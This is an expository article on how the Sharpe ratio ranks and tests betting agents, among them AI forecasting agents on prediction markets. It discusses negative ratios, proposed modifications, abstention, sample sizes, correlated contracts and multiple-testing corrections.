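But B staked a dollar, not 11 cents, and lost an average of 20 cents. Sharpe draws this distinction in *Morningstar's Risk-Adjusted Ratings*, with an example of two funds that both did worse than Treasury bills. Fund X had a better average return than fund Y and less risk, but Y had the higher Sharpe ratio. For an investor who put everything into a single fund, Sharpe writes, X was less bad than Y, regardless of how much that investor disliked risk. But for an investor who wanted a standard deviation of about 10% and could lend at the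 riskless rate, a half-and-half mixture of Y and lending was better than X, and the Sharpe ratio is meant for this second kind of investor.

Someone who hopes to earn more than idle money has to accept some risk, and can reasonably ask which strategy earns most at a given level of risk. It is harder to see why a losing bettor would want a particular level of risk, because if two strategies both lose on average, the best mixture of either with cash is all cash. Sharpe acknowledges in *Morningstar's Performance Measures* that nobody would knowingly invest in funds like these, but maintains that the comparison remains valid after the fact "if the preconditions for its use were in effect".

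That condition would hold for bettors if A and B had each expected to win, decided in advance how much risk to take, and set their stakes to match. It fails when a test gives every agent a dollar per event and makes the agent bet all of it. In *Don't use quotients to calculate performance*, Gómez-Bezares and Gómez-Bezares (2015) object more generally that by the time the results arrive, it is too late to change the leverage.

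The defence also depends on comparing strategies at equal risk. Suppose instead that B stakes 20 cents per event, so that both bettors lose 4 cents on average. B's standard deviation is then $1.78 and A's is $1.00, so anyone who dislikes risk would prefer A. Ranking losing bettors at equal average loss always reverses their ranking at equal risk, whereas among winning bettors the one with the higher ratio both gains more at equal risk and takes less risk at equal gain.

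### The chance of finishing ahead

Another defence is that the fund with the highest Sharpe ratio is the one most likely to outperform a risk-free investment. Scholz and Wilkens (2005), in *The Sharpe Ratio's Market Climate Bias*, attribute this argument to McLeod and van Vuuren. Gómez-Bezares and Gómez-Bezares derive the same connection by assuming that returns follow a bell curve.

Single bets do not follow a normal distribution. After one bet, A has a 48% chance of being ahead and B has a 0.8% chance, the opposite of their ranking. After a thousand one-dollar bets, the chances match the ranking, at about 10% for A and 18% for B. B's higher rank then reflects a real advantage, but only in the chance of being ahead, since B's average loss by that point is $200 and A's is $40.

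Bacon (2016), in *How sharp is the Sharpe-ratio?*, takes a similar view of the information ratio, considering it self-evident that a manager who is going to underperform should do so inconsistently. That makes sense for someone who cares only about finishing ahead, because a volatile strategy at least offers a chance of that. It makes less sense for someone who has to pay the losses, and it is hard to reconcile with dividing by the standard deviation, which is done because volatility is considered bad.

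The Spaulding Group's *M-squared's view of negative Sharpe ratios* suggests that a riskier portfolio should have lost much more than its benchmark in a bad period, so one that lost only the same amount deserves some credit. Akeda, in *Another Interpretation of Negative Sharpe Ratio*, also defends reading the ratio the same way whatever its sign, using a line that relates expected return to risk. These arguments suit stock funds, which tend to fall together when the market falls. But B's volatility comes from the long odds on separate events, so there is no bad market in which B should have been expected to lose more.

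### Multiplying by the standard deviation

Israelsen (2005), in *A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio*, proposes changing the denominator when the average excess return is negative. Magiera (2010), in *Refining the Sharpe Ratio (Digest Summary)*, describes the change as an exponent on the standard deviation, equal to the excess return divided by its own absolute value:

$$S_{\text{mod}} = \frac{E[D]}{\sigma(D)^{\,E[D]/|E[D]|}}$$

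The exponent is 1 for a winning strategy, so its Sharpe ratio is unchanged. For a losing strategy the exponent is −1, which means multiplying by σ instead of dividing by it. A then scores −0.04 × 1.00 = −0.040 and B scores −0.20 × 8.91 = −1.78, so A ranks higher, as most people would expect.

However, a losing bettor's score now depends on the size of the stake. Halving every stake halves both the average loss and the standard deviation, so it divides the score by four. If B stakes 10 cents per event instead of a dollar, B's score rises to −0.018 and B is again ahead of A. The two are level when B stakes about 15 cents. This is partly reasonable, because a losing bettor who stakes less loses less. But a losing agent can now climb the ranking by staking less on the same bad contracts, whereas a winning agent's score is the same at any stake.

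Multiplication also lets a low standard deviation offset a large loss. A bettor who pays 98 cents for contracts worth 90 loses 8.2 cents per dollar, twice as much as A, but has a standard deviation of only 31 cents. This bettor's modified score is −0.025, better than A's −0.040.

The change also puts positive and negative scores in different units. Measuring returns in cents instead of dollars multiplies the negative scores by 10,000 and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so averaging an agent's scores across several kinds of event would give an arbitrary result. Bacon rejects the change as "a nonsense".

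### Removing the effect of a bad market

Scholz and Wilkens look for the trouble in the market conditions of the period. They split a fund's monthly excess return into three parts: a constant α that reflects the manager's skill, a multiple β of the market's excess return, and random variation specific to the fund. If the market's excess return has mean m and standard deviation s over the period, and the fund's own variation has standard deviation v, the Sharpe ratio is

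$$S = \frac{\alpha + \beta m}{\sqrt{\beta^2 s^2 + v^2}}$$

When the market falls far enough to make the numerator negative, a larger v brings the ratio closer to zero. A poorly diversified fund then rises in the ranking without any skill on the manager's part.

Scholz and Wilkens found this pattern when they ranked 532 US stock funds over successive three-year periods from 1994 to 2004. The funds with the least fund-specific variation had an average rank better than 200 in strong markets, but between 300 and 400 in weak ones. Funds with a lot of fund-specific variation showed roughly the opposite pattern.

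Their "normalized" Sharpe ratio keeps each fund's α, β and v but replaces m and s with long-run values, which for US stocks from 1926 to 2004 are 0.65% and 5.48% a month. For example, two funds might have no skill (α = 0) and follow the market one for one (β = 1) in a period when the market loses 1% a month relative to Treasury bills, with a standard deviation of 5%. If the first fund has no variation of its own (v = 0) and the second has a v of 5%, their ordinary ratios are −0.20 and −0.14. Their normalized ratios are 0.12 and 0.09, which puts the better-diversified fund first. In the actual data, normalizing lowered the funds with the most variation of their own by an average of up to 127 places in weak markets.

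*Refinements to the Sharpe ratio* (2006) compares several proposed repairs and concludes that only the normalized ratio gives meaningful results in every kind of market. For bets on unrelated events, however, the normalized ratio is the same as the ordinary Sharpe ratio. These bets have no common market to follow, so β is zero and the formula reduces to α/v, the bettor's average excess return divided by its standard deviation. A and B therefore keep their ratios of −0.040 and −0.022. Even for funds, the original problem returns when α is so negative that the fund would lose in an average market.

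### Subtracting a penalty

Gómez-Bezares and Gómez-Bezares avoid division by subtracting a fixed multiple t of the standard deviation from the average return, where t is the market's own Sharpe ratio. Bettors have no such market, so someone has to choose t. With t set to 0.1 and returns measured against idle cash, the three agents rank in a sensible order: one that never bets scores 0, A scores −0.14 and B scores −1.09.

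The difficulty appears among winning bettors. The longshot in the last section doubles the bettor's money on average, but its $14 standard deviation gives it a score of −0.40, below not betting. Every profitable bet with a Sharpe ratio under 0.1 gets a negative score, and a smaller stake only brings that score closer to zero. In *Morningstar's Risk-Adjusted Ratings*, Sharpe makes the related objection that an investor who maximises a linear function of mean and standard deviation will tend to invest either everything or nothing.

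The monotone Sharpe ratio makes no attempt to rank losing bettors, since it gives them all 0, level with abstaining.

### Betting on only some of the events

So far A and B have bet on every event, but most bettors pass on some. If those events are counted as zero returns, the more of them a bettor passes on, the closer the ratio moves to zero.

Suppose an agent bets on a share f of all events. On those events its excess return has mean μ and standard deviation σ, so its ratio per bet is S = μ/σ. On the others its excess return is 0. The mean over all events is fμ. The average squared excess is f(σ² + μ²), and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

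$$f(\sigma^2+\mu^2) - f^2\mu^2 = f\left[\sigma^2 + (1-f)\mu^2\right]$$

Dividing the mean by the square root of the variance gives the ratio over all events:

$$S_{\text{all}} = \frac{\sqrt{f}\,S}{\sqrt{1+(1-f)S^2}} \approx \sqrt{f}\,S$$

The approximation is good because ratios for single events are usually small. With S = 0.20 and f = 0.10, it gives 0.063, and the exact result is 0.062. Skipping events multiplies the mean by f but the standard deviation by about √f, because the remaining bets are as volatile as before. If A skips half the events at random, its average loss falls to 2 cents, as it would with half the stake, but its ratio moves from −0.040 to −0.028.

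In *Does backtester Sharpe Ratio calculation include days when Algo has no positions?*, a user of Quantopian, a now-closed platform for testing trading algorithms, reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.60 on the days when the algorithm held investments and 0.66 when idle days were counted as zero returns. By the square-root rule, the algorithm would have been invested on about 6% of days. The user argued that including the zeros made the ratio of little value. A staff member replied that the ratio was meant to describe the strategy's return relative to its risk, and that the effectiveness of its bets was a slightly different question.

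The evidence that an agent has skill is nearly the same whether the record covers only its bets or all events, with skipped events counted as zeros. A common measure of that evidence is the t-statistic, which is the average result divided by its standard error (the typical distance between an estimated average and the true one). For independent results, it equals the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of results. An agent with a ratio of 0.20 on 100 bets has a t-statistic of 0.20 × 10, or 2.0. If those 100 bets came from 1,000 events, the ratio over all events is 0.062 and the t-statistic is 0.062 × 31.6, which is still about 2.0. The 900 added zeros cut the ratio by more than two thirds but add almost no information about the quality of the bets.

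The choice of record affects rankings. Suppose a second agent bets on all 1,000 events with a Sharpe ratio of 0.10. The selective agent ranks above it if only bets count, but below it if all events count.

Scoring only the bets placed rewards an agent for being choosy. An extra bet of the usual size and volatility raises this ratio only if its expected gain is at least about the average of the others, so an agent has a reason to turn down profitable bets that fall below that average. If all events count, including those the agent doesn't bet on, an extra bet raises the ratio as long as its expected gain is more than about half that average. Counting all events therefore gives an agent more credit for finding many opportunities, though it can still discourage small profitable bets that would raise expected total profit.

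If the Sharpe ratio counts all events, a losing agent can raise its score by betting less often. If A bets on a quarter of the events, its ratio rises to −0.020 and A overtakes B, which still bets on every event. As A bets on fewer events, its ratio gets closer to 0, which is by convention the score of an agent that never bets. If the ratio counts only placed bets, A stays at −0.040 however rarely it bets.

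### Agents that have to bet

Some tests do not let the agent decline to bet. In Yang and colleagues' main test, a fixed rule spends the whole budget for each market on Yes if the model's probability is higher than the price, and on No otherwise. At a price of 50 cents, the rule bets the same amount whether the model's probability is 51% or 90%.

A rule that requires a bet on every event can hide skill. Suppose a model agrees with the market on 80% of events and on the other 20% finds bets with an expected gain of 10 cents per dollar before fees. Fees are 2 cents per dollar, and the standard deviation is about $1 per dollar bet. If the model has to bet on everything, its average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 cents, so its Sharpe ratio is also zero. If it makes the same forecasts but can pass when it agrees with the market, it gains an average of 8 cents on each bet it makes, and its ratio is about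 0.08 on those bets and 0.036 over all events.

Yang and colleagues also describe a rule that spends the whole budget but still lets an agent abstain in effect. An agent with a certain degree of risk aversion splits its dollar between Yes and No in proportion to its own probabilities. If it gives an event a 70% chance and a Yes contract costs 70 cents, it buys one Yes contract for 70 cents and one No contract for 30 cents, and gets back one dollar whatever happens. Ignoring fees, an agent that agrees with the market therefore gets the same result as if it had not bet.

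In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied several betting rules to one set of forecasts from Raven-Agent, an AI system that had traded on the prediction market Polymarket. The probabilities and prices were fixed, so only the rules for choosing and sizing bets could change the results. The researchers valued unsettled bets at the latest market price.

| Rule | Bets | Return on money staked | Sharpe ratio of bets placed |
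|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast with a positive expected gain, $10 each | 58 | −10.7% | −0.20 |
| Only if the forecast beats the price by over 5 points, $10 each | 48 | −9.3% | −0.16 |
| All of Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | −4.7% | −0.09 |
| The same filters, with varying stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +0.42 |

Raven-Agent's filters reject a bet if, for example, the market data are out of date, the model's confidence is low or too few people are trading the contract. Rejecting 16 of the 58 bets reduced the loss from $62 to $20, so the rejected bets lost about 26% of the money staked on them. Because the filters kept most of the bets, counting the rejected ones as zeros would move the third ratio only from −0.09 to about −0.08. Rejecting all 58 would have scored 0, which is better than each of the first three rules scored.

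The evidence that the filters helped is weak. Wang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded bets. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from −0.46 to 0.06 without any filters and from −0.41 to 0.22 with all of them. Only the last rule has an interval entirely above zero, from 0.11 to 0.76, but it also changes the stakes, betting a quarter of the amount that would maximise long-run growth if the forecasts were correct, within certain limits. Even the first rule was far from forced betting, because Raven-Agent had already chosen these bets from many more markets. In one run it scanned 1,544 markets and picked 12 for closer study.

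When agents are free to pass, a comparison of total profits can reward inactivity. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed the trading in four sets of contracts from Kalshi, a US prediction market, and gave each agent $1,000 per set. An agent built on the small language model GPT-4.1 nano lost $110.62 in total, while one that traded at random lost $5.13. The random agent lost slightly more per contract, about 6.2 cents compared with the language model's 5.3. But it traded 83 contracts, while the language model traded 2,077 despite being instructed to be conservative and trade only when it saw a clear edge. A third agent, which followed a simple rule based on recent price movements, made no trades in the college football contracts and so scored 0 there, while the language model lost $34.

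## Estimating the ratio from a small number of events

Raven-Agent's 42 filtered bets had a Sharpe ratio of −0.09, with an interval from about −0.4 to 0.2. The width of such an interval depends mainly on the number of independent events. Sharpe ratios per event are so small that it takes hundreds of events to distinguish skill from luck.

### The link to the t-statistic

The t-statistic of independent results is the Sharpe ratio times √n, as the last section noted, because the standard error of their average is the sample standard deviation s divided by √n:

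$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,\hat{S}$$

Pav (2021), in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, remarks that most practitioners seem unaware of this link, and that Sharpe apparently missed it too.

The bettor who won six of ten bets at 50 cents had a ratio of 0.19, which gives a t-statistic of 0.61. With ten results, a t-statistic has to be above about 2.26 or below −2.26 to be significant at the 5% level. An agent with a true average of zero would produce one that extreme only 5% of the time. The number of wins is not significant either, since someone who picks sides by tossing a coin has a 38% chance of winning at least six of ten bets. A bettor who won 60 of 100 would have nearly the same ratio, 0.20, but a t-statistic of 2.0, and a coin-tosser has only a 3% chance of doing that well.

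If the results are normally distributed, the exact distribution of the sample ratio is a rescaled version of the t-statistic's. *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (Benhamou, 2018) uses this to calculate the sample ratio's bias. On average, the sample ratio is further from zero than the true ratio, by 77% with three results, 7.5% with 12 and less than 2% with 48. This makes winning bettors look better than they are and losing bettors look worse. With more than a few dozen events, the bias matters much less than random error.

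### Standard errors and skewness

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived standard errors for the ratio itself. For independent results that follow a bell curve, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat{S}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+S^2/2}{n}}$$

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the mean, and S²/2 from uncertainty about the standard deviation. The second term hardly matters for single events. Even with a ratio of 0.20, it adds only 1% to the standard error, so 1/√n is a good approximation. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The interval is −0.43 to 0.82 for the bettor with six wins out of ten, and just above zero to 0.40 for the one with 60 out of 100.

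Bets rarely follow a bell curve. Pav credits Mertens with a version that allows for other shapes:

$$\text{SE}(\hat{S}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma_3 S+\frac{\gamma_4+2}{4}S^2}{n}}$$

Here γ₃ is the skewness and γ₄ the excess kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance comes from rare, extreme results. Both are zero for a normal distribution, so the formula reduces to Lo's in that case.

The skewness term appears because errors in the mean and in the standard deviation are related. If a buyer of longshots happens to win more often than expected, the estimated mean and standard deviation are both too high, and the two errors partly cancel in the ratio. If a buyer of favourites happens to lose less often than expected, the estimated mean is too high and the standard deviation is too low, so both errors raise the ratio.

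For repeated bets at one price and one true probability, the formula becomes simpler. The excess kurtosis of a two-outcome bet always equals γ₃² − 2, which makes the expression under the root a perfect square:

$$\text{SE}(\hat{S}) \approx \frac{1-\gamma_3 S/2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here are the standard errors for 100 bets of each of the three kinds compared earlier:

| Bet | Sharpe ratio | Skewness | Lo's standard error | Mertens' standard error |
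|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite (97% at $0.95) | 0.117 | −5.5 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| Near-even bet (55% at $0.50) | 0.101 | −0.2 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Longshot (2% at $0.01) | 0.071 | +6.9 | 0.100 | 0.076 |

With either formula, the standard error after 100 bets is about as large as the ratio itself.

### How many events it takes

A test can miss real skill as well as mistake luck for it. The probability of detecting a real difference is the power of the test. The t-statistic of an agent with true ratio S varies around √n × S with a standard deviation of about 1. For it to exceed 1.96, the 5% threshold in a large sample, with a probability of 80%, √n × S has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80. Squaring gives

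$$n \approx \frac{7.85}{S^2}$$

Pav's figure for the numerator is 7.87, and it drops to 3.86 for a test with only 50% power.

| True ratio per event | Events for 50% power | Events for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,540 | about 3,140 |
| 0.10 | about 385 | about 785 |
| 0.20 | about 95 | about 195 |

Halving the ratio quadruples the number of events needed. By this rule, the buyer of favourites needs about 570 events, the bettor on near-even events 780 and the buyer of longshots 1,540. The rule is rough for favourites and longshots because the chance of mistaking luck for an edge depends on how much results would vary if the market price were right, not on how much they vary at the true probability. A test that counts wins needs roughly 800 events for favourites or 1,100 for longshots.

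With only 100 events, an agent with a true ratio of 0.10 has about a 17% chance of a significantly positive result. Such a result requires a measured ratio of about 0.20 or more, which is at least twice the true figure. Short tests therefore tend to exaggerate the skill of the agents that pass them.

### Records without a win or without a loss

The formulas above describe a smooth range of possible ratios. In a short record of extreme bets, only a few values are possible. If every bet has the same price q and the bettor wins a share w of them, the sample ratio is the single-bet formula with w in place of the true probability (dividing by n when calculating the variance):

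$$\hat{S} = \frac{w-q}{\sqrt{w(1-w)}}$$

Suppose a bettor makes 50 longshot bets at 1 cent on events with a true probability of 2%. The true Sharpe ratio is 0.071, and the possible results are as follows.

| Wins out of 50 | Probability | Sample Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | undefined |
| 1 | 37% | 0.071 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.153 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.211 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 0.258 or more |

If a bettor never wins, every bet loses exactly one dollar, so the standard deviation is zero and the ratio has no finite value. This happens more than a third of the time to a bettor whose bets pay back twice the stake on average.

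Mertens' formula gives a standard error of 0.107 in this case, which would normally suggest a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.28. But the sample ratio can't fall between −0.14 and 0.07, or between 0.071 and 0.153. An interval calculated directly from the number of wins represents the uncertainty better. One win in 50 is consistent with a true win probability from 0.05% to 10.6%, and those limits correspond to ratios of −0.42 and 0.31.

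A positive ratio is also weak evidence of skill here. If the longshots were fairly priced, with a true probability of 1%, the bettor would still have a 39% chance of at least one win, which would give a ratio of 0.071 or higher. The skilled bettor has a 64% chance of at least one win.

Bets on favourites have the opposite problem, because a short record often contains no losses. Suppose an agent without skill buys 20 contracts at 95 cents on events with a true probability of 95%. It has a 36% chance of winning all 20, in which case every bet gains 5.3 cents per dollar, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is infinite. With one loss the ratio is 0, and with two it is −0.17. Even an agent that overpays, buying at 95 cents when the true probability is 93%, has a 23% chance of a perfect record. At the fair price, an agent without skill would have to make 59 bets before its chance of a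 perfect record fell below 5%.

Correcting for skewness doesn't solve this, because the correction uses the skewness of the observed results. Pav gives the example of a hedge fund that secretly writes insurance and has had no claims in five years. Its true average return may be zero or negative, but its returns so far include no losses from claims. Pav concludes that historical data cannot be used to detect skewness, for the same reason that skewness makes the ratio unreliable.

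A fund's analyst has to guess at the missing losses, but the price of an event contract implies how often a bet will lose. At 95 cents, a bet should lose about one time in 20, even if no loss has occurred yet. An analyst can therefore simulate an agent without skill by drawing each event's outcome with the market price as its probability, and count how often the simulated agent does at least as well as the real one. Total profit is a better measure for this comparison than the ratio because it is always defined. The method works with any mixture of prices, but it assumes that the prices are correct and, unless the simulation includes the connections between events, that the events are independent.

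### Comparing two agents on the same events

When two agents bet on the same events, the standard error of each ratio is a poor guide to whether one agent is better. Some of their good and bad luck is shared, and shared luck drops out of the difference. Jobson and Korkie proposed a test for the difference between two Sharpe ratios in 1981, and Memmel corrected its formula in 2003. For independent results that follow a bell curve, the corrected standard error is

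$$\text{SE}(\hat{S}_1-\hat{S}_2) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)+\frac{1}{2}\left(S_1^2+S_2^2-2\rho^2S_1S_2\right)}{n}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' excess returns. For small ratios, the first term in the numerator dominates. It is 2 when the agents' results are unrelated, and close to zero when they are nearly identical.

When contracts cost 50 cents and every agent bets a dollar, the correlation between two agents' profits is about twice the share of events on which they agree, minus 1. This is because two agents gain or lose the same amount when they choose the same side, and one gains what the other loses when they choose opposite sides.

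| Share of events on which they agree | Correlation | Events for 80% power | Disagreements the better agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | about 1,580 | 55% |
| 80% | 0.6 | about 640 | 62.5% |
| 90% | 0.8 | about 320 | 75% |

Only events on which the agents disagree help show which agent is better. If they agree on 90% of events, 320 events include only 32 disagreements, but these are enough because the better agent has to win three quarters of them to be this far ahead.

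However, the true differences between agents that often agree are likely to be smaller than this. O'Connor (2024), in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, makes the same point about mutual funds with similar methods. Their returns are highly correlated, which makes differences between their ratios easier to detect, but many of the true differences are probably still too small to detect.

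The Jobson–Korkie test is not valid when results are more extreme than a bell curve would allow or depend on earlier results. For such cases, Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust Performance Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, recommend a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the observed data. For two agents betting on unrelated events, it works like this:

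1. Draw n events at random from the record, allowing repeats, and keep both agents' results on each event together.
2. Calculate the difference between the two ratios in the new sample, subtract the difference in the real record, and divide by the new sample's standard error.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and use the spread of the outcomes to construct an interval around the real difference.
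4. Declare the ratios different if the interval excludes zero.

When results depend on earlier ones, the method draws blocks of consecutive results instead of single ones.

A bootstrap can only reuse results that have already happened. If an agent won all 20 of its bets on favourites, every new sample will also contain 20 wins and give an infinite ratio. If a buyer of longshots won once in 50 bets, 36% of the new samples will contain no wins. The method therefore works for irregular results when there are enough of them, but it can't account for rare results that are missing from the record.

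O'Connor criticises Ledoit and Wolf for ignoring statistical power. Their example compares two hedge funds over ten years, and O'Connor calculates that the correlation between the funds' returns is 0.00, which makes the test far too weak. O'Connor argues that with such low power even the best methods hardly do better than random number generators at determining significance. The objection is to treating "no significant difference" as evidence that two agents are equally good, not to the bootstrap itself, which can give a good interval even when that interval is very wide.

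### Contracts that settle together

All of these calculations count independent events, but a prediction market can offer many contracts on one event. Suppose a market offers ten contracts on whether tomorrow's highest temperature in a city will exceed 70 degrees, 71 degrees and so on. An agent that expects a hot day buys Yes on all ten. If the day turns out cool, the agent loses all or most of these bets together, so the ten contracts are closer to one large bet than to ten small ones.

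If each event has m contracts, and the excess returns on any two contracts under the same event have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger than the independent formula gives by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)r$$

For example, an agent might have a ratio of 0.10 on 1,000 contracts, ten on each of 100 events. Treating the contracts as independent gives a t-statistic of 3.2, which looks like strong evidence of skill. But if contracts on the same event have a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 1,000 contracts are equivalent to only about 270 independent ones. The t-statistic falls to 1.6, which is not significant.

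The correlation can also be negative. Suppose exactly one of ten teams will win a championship and a Yes contract on each team costs 10 cents. An agent that bets $1 on every team wins $9 on one and loses $1 on each of the other nine, so its total profit is always zero. The formula for independent bets gives the average profit a standard error of 95 cents, but the true standard error is zero.

The simplest remedy is to add up an agent's profits within each event and treat the total as one result. The ratio is then per event instead of per contract, so its size will change, but the same outcome is no longer counted several times in the t-statistic. Another option is to keep the ratio per contract and use a bootstrap that draws events with all their contracts. To compare two agents, either method can be applied to the differences between their results.

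Separate events can also be connected. Contracts on elections in fifty states cover fifty events, but a single nationwide polling error could decide many of them. Grouping contracts by the exchange's event labels would miss this, so someone has to judge which events belong together. If the record includes only one election night, resampling cannot show how an agent would do on another.

The corrections that analysts use for funds mostly address correlation over time. When each return has a correlation of ν with the previous one, Pav corrects the test by multiplying the ratio by √((1 − ν)/(1 + ν)). A correlation of 0.1 then lowers the t-statistic by about 10%. Lo found that correlation between monthly returns can cause a hedge fund's annual ratio to be overstated by up to 65%. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues,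 2026) derives standard errors for returns whose volatile periods come in clusters. These methods suit daily or monthly returns, but event contracts are correlated mainly by subject, and two contracts on the same election may be far apart in a list sorted by date.

### More observations or more time

Measuring an ordinary fund's returns more often does little to help detect skill. The sample-size rule gives the required length of the record in the ratio's unit of time, so an annual ratio gives a number of years. A fund with a true annual ratio of 1 needs about eight years of returns for 80% power, whether they are daily or monthly.

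In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado calculates the shortest record that would show, with 95% confidence, that a fund with a measured annual ratio of 1 has a true ratio above zero. If returns follow a bell curve, the answer is 2.71 years with daily returns, 2.75 with weekly returns and 2.90 with monthly returns. The daily record has about 20 times as many observations as the monthly one but is only ten weeks shorter. If we ignore compounding, a fund's average return over two years depends only on its starting and ending values. Measuring returns more often during those two years improves the estimate of the standard deviation but not the estimate of the mean.

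This reasoning does not apply to one-off events. Each event that settles adds a new outcome, so the amount of information depends on the number of events, not on how long they take to settle. A thousand unrelated basketball games in one season provide as much information as a thousand spread over ten years, if the agent's skill stays the same.

The problem of having few events also applies to contracts that have not settled yet. An agent that buys a contract at 50 cents and holds it for six months could record about 180 daily price changes, but these add up to the final gain or loss of 50 cents, and the agent made only one decision. Counting them as 180 bets would overstate the evidence about its forecasting. If the agent instead makes a new decision every day about whether to hold the contract, its trading can show skill on each of those days.

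### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio

Two records with the same ratio can provide very different amounts of evidence. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, combine the ratio, the length of the record, the skewness and the kurtosis in a single number, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio:

$$\text{PSR}(S^*) = \Phi\left(\frac{(\hat{S}-S^*)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\hat{S}+\frac{\gamma_4+2}{4}\hat{S}^2}}\right)$$

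S* is the ratio to beat, such as 0, which represents no skill, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability using the bell curve. A result of 0.95 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold in a one-sided test for whether the ratio is above S*.

López de Prado gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and a ratio of 0.458 per month. If the returns followed a bell curve, the probabilistic ratio against a benchmark of zero would be 0.982. But the fund's skewness of −2.4 and high kurtosis lower the figure to 0.913. With a third year of similar returns, it would rise to 0.953.

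The probabilistic ratio reverses the ranking of the two 100-bet records compared earlier. The record with a $49 win had a lower Sharpe ratio than the same record with that win cut to $1 (0.141 compared with 0.226), but its probabilistic ratio is higher (above 0.999 compared with 0.984) because the skewness correction greatly reduces its standard error. This order is right, because a bettor would make $70 or more on these bets only about four times in 10,000 if all the contracts were fairly priced.

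The probabilistic Sharpe ratio is less reliable when there are fewer wins. The buyer of 50 longshots at 1 cent who wins twice has a probabilistic ratio of 0.953, which just passes the 5% threshold. But if 1 cent were the fair price, the buyer would still have a 9% chance of winning at least twice. The measure is undefined for the agent that wins all 20 of its bets on favourites, because skewness and kurtosis cannot be calculated when every result is the same.

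Bailey and López de Prado also solve the formula for the minimum track record length, the number of results at which a given measured ratio would reach a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, with the ratios and skewness in the earlier table, this is about 350 bets on favourites, 270 on near-even events and 300 on longshots. These figures are much lower than the sample sizes for 80% power, mainly because they assume that the measured ratio equals the true one. The measured ratio will be lower than the true one about half the time, so an agent tested on exactly this many events would have only about an even chance of passing. The figure for longshots is also too low, because 300 bets bring about six wins, and a bettor who pays a fair price has about an 8% chance of winning at least that often, rather than the 5% implied by 95% confidence.

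### Picking the best of many agents

A significance test designed for a single agent is not valid for the winner of a competition. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* describes a researcher who tries 100 variables to explain some data. A t-statistic of 2.0 is significant at the 5% level for a single test, but with 100 tests some will reach that level by chance. The same problem arises when testing many agents, or many versions of one agent with different prompts, filters or betting rules.

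*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction. It uses the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, but replaces the benchmark of zero with the ratio that the best of N agents without skill would be expected to reach. This is approximately

$$S^* \approx \sigma_S\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

where σ_S is the standard deviation of the ratios across agents, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard errors.

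Suppose 20 agents without skill each bet on 100 events at 50 cents, independently of one another. Their ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.10, and the formula gives an expected maximum of 0.19. The expected maximum rises to 0.25 with 100 agents. It falls as the number of events grows, to about 0.06 for 20 agents after 1,000 events.

Suppose the best of the 20 agents won 62 of its 100 bets. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.25, and its probabilistic ratio against zero is 0.99, which would be convincing if it were the only agent. Its deflated ratio is 0.70, well short of 0.95. In this simple case we can also calculate the chance of such a result from luck alone. A coin-tosser wins 62 or more bets out of 100 about 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 coin-tossers does so is 19%.

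Choosing N is difficult. Agents that bet on the same events often make the same bets, so 20 agents may amount to only a few independent attempts, and using N = 20 would then be too strict. But an agent's developers may have tried dozens of versions and entered only the best one, in which case the number of agents in the competition is too small a value for N. If some agents really are better than others, the standard deviation across agents also includes differences in skill as well as luck, which makes the benchmark too high for testing whether the best agent has any skill.

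### What a significant result means

López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, identify five common errors in the use of the ratio:

1. People report it without testing whether it is statistically significant.
2. They wrongly assume that returns are independent and follow the same bell curve.
3. They ignore the power of the test and the minimum length of record it requires.
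4. They read a p-value as the probability that a strategy has no skill.
5. They don't correct for having tried many strategies and selected the best.

The p-value is the probability that an agent without skill would do at least as well as the one observed. The probability that the agent has no skill also depends on how common skill is and how likely the test is to detect it. Against a benchmark of zero, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio is approximately 1 minus a one-sided p-value, so a value of 0.95 doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being skilled.

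Suppose 10 of 100 agents have a true ratio of 0.10 and the other 90 have a true ratio of zero. Each bets on 100 independent events, and passes if its estimated ratio is positive and significant at the two-sided 5% level. On average, 1.7 of the skilled agents pass, and so do 2.3 of the unskilled ones, each of which has a 2.5% chance of passing. An agent that passes is therefore more likely to be unskilled than skilled, even though its p-value is below 5%.

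With 1,000 events each, about 8.9 of the skilled agents and still only 2.3 of the others would pass, so about 20% of the agents that pass would be unskilled. An earlier version of the paper, *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, recommends methods for estimating this percentage, known as the false discovery rate. For a new kind of agent, the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how many are skilled. If only one of the 100 agents had a true ratio of 0.10, about 74% of those that passed after 1,000 events would be unskilled.

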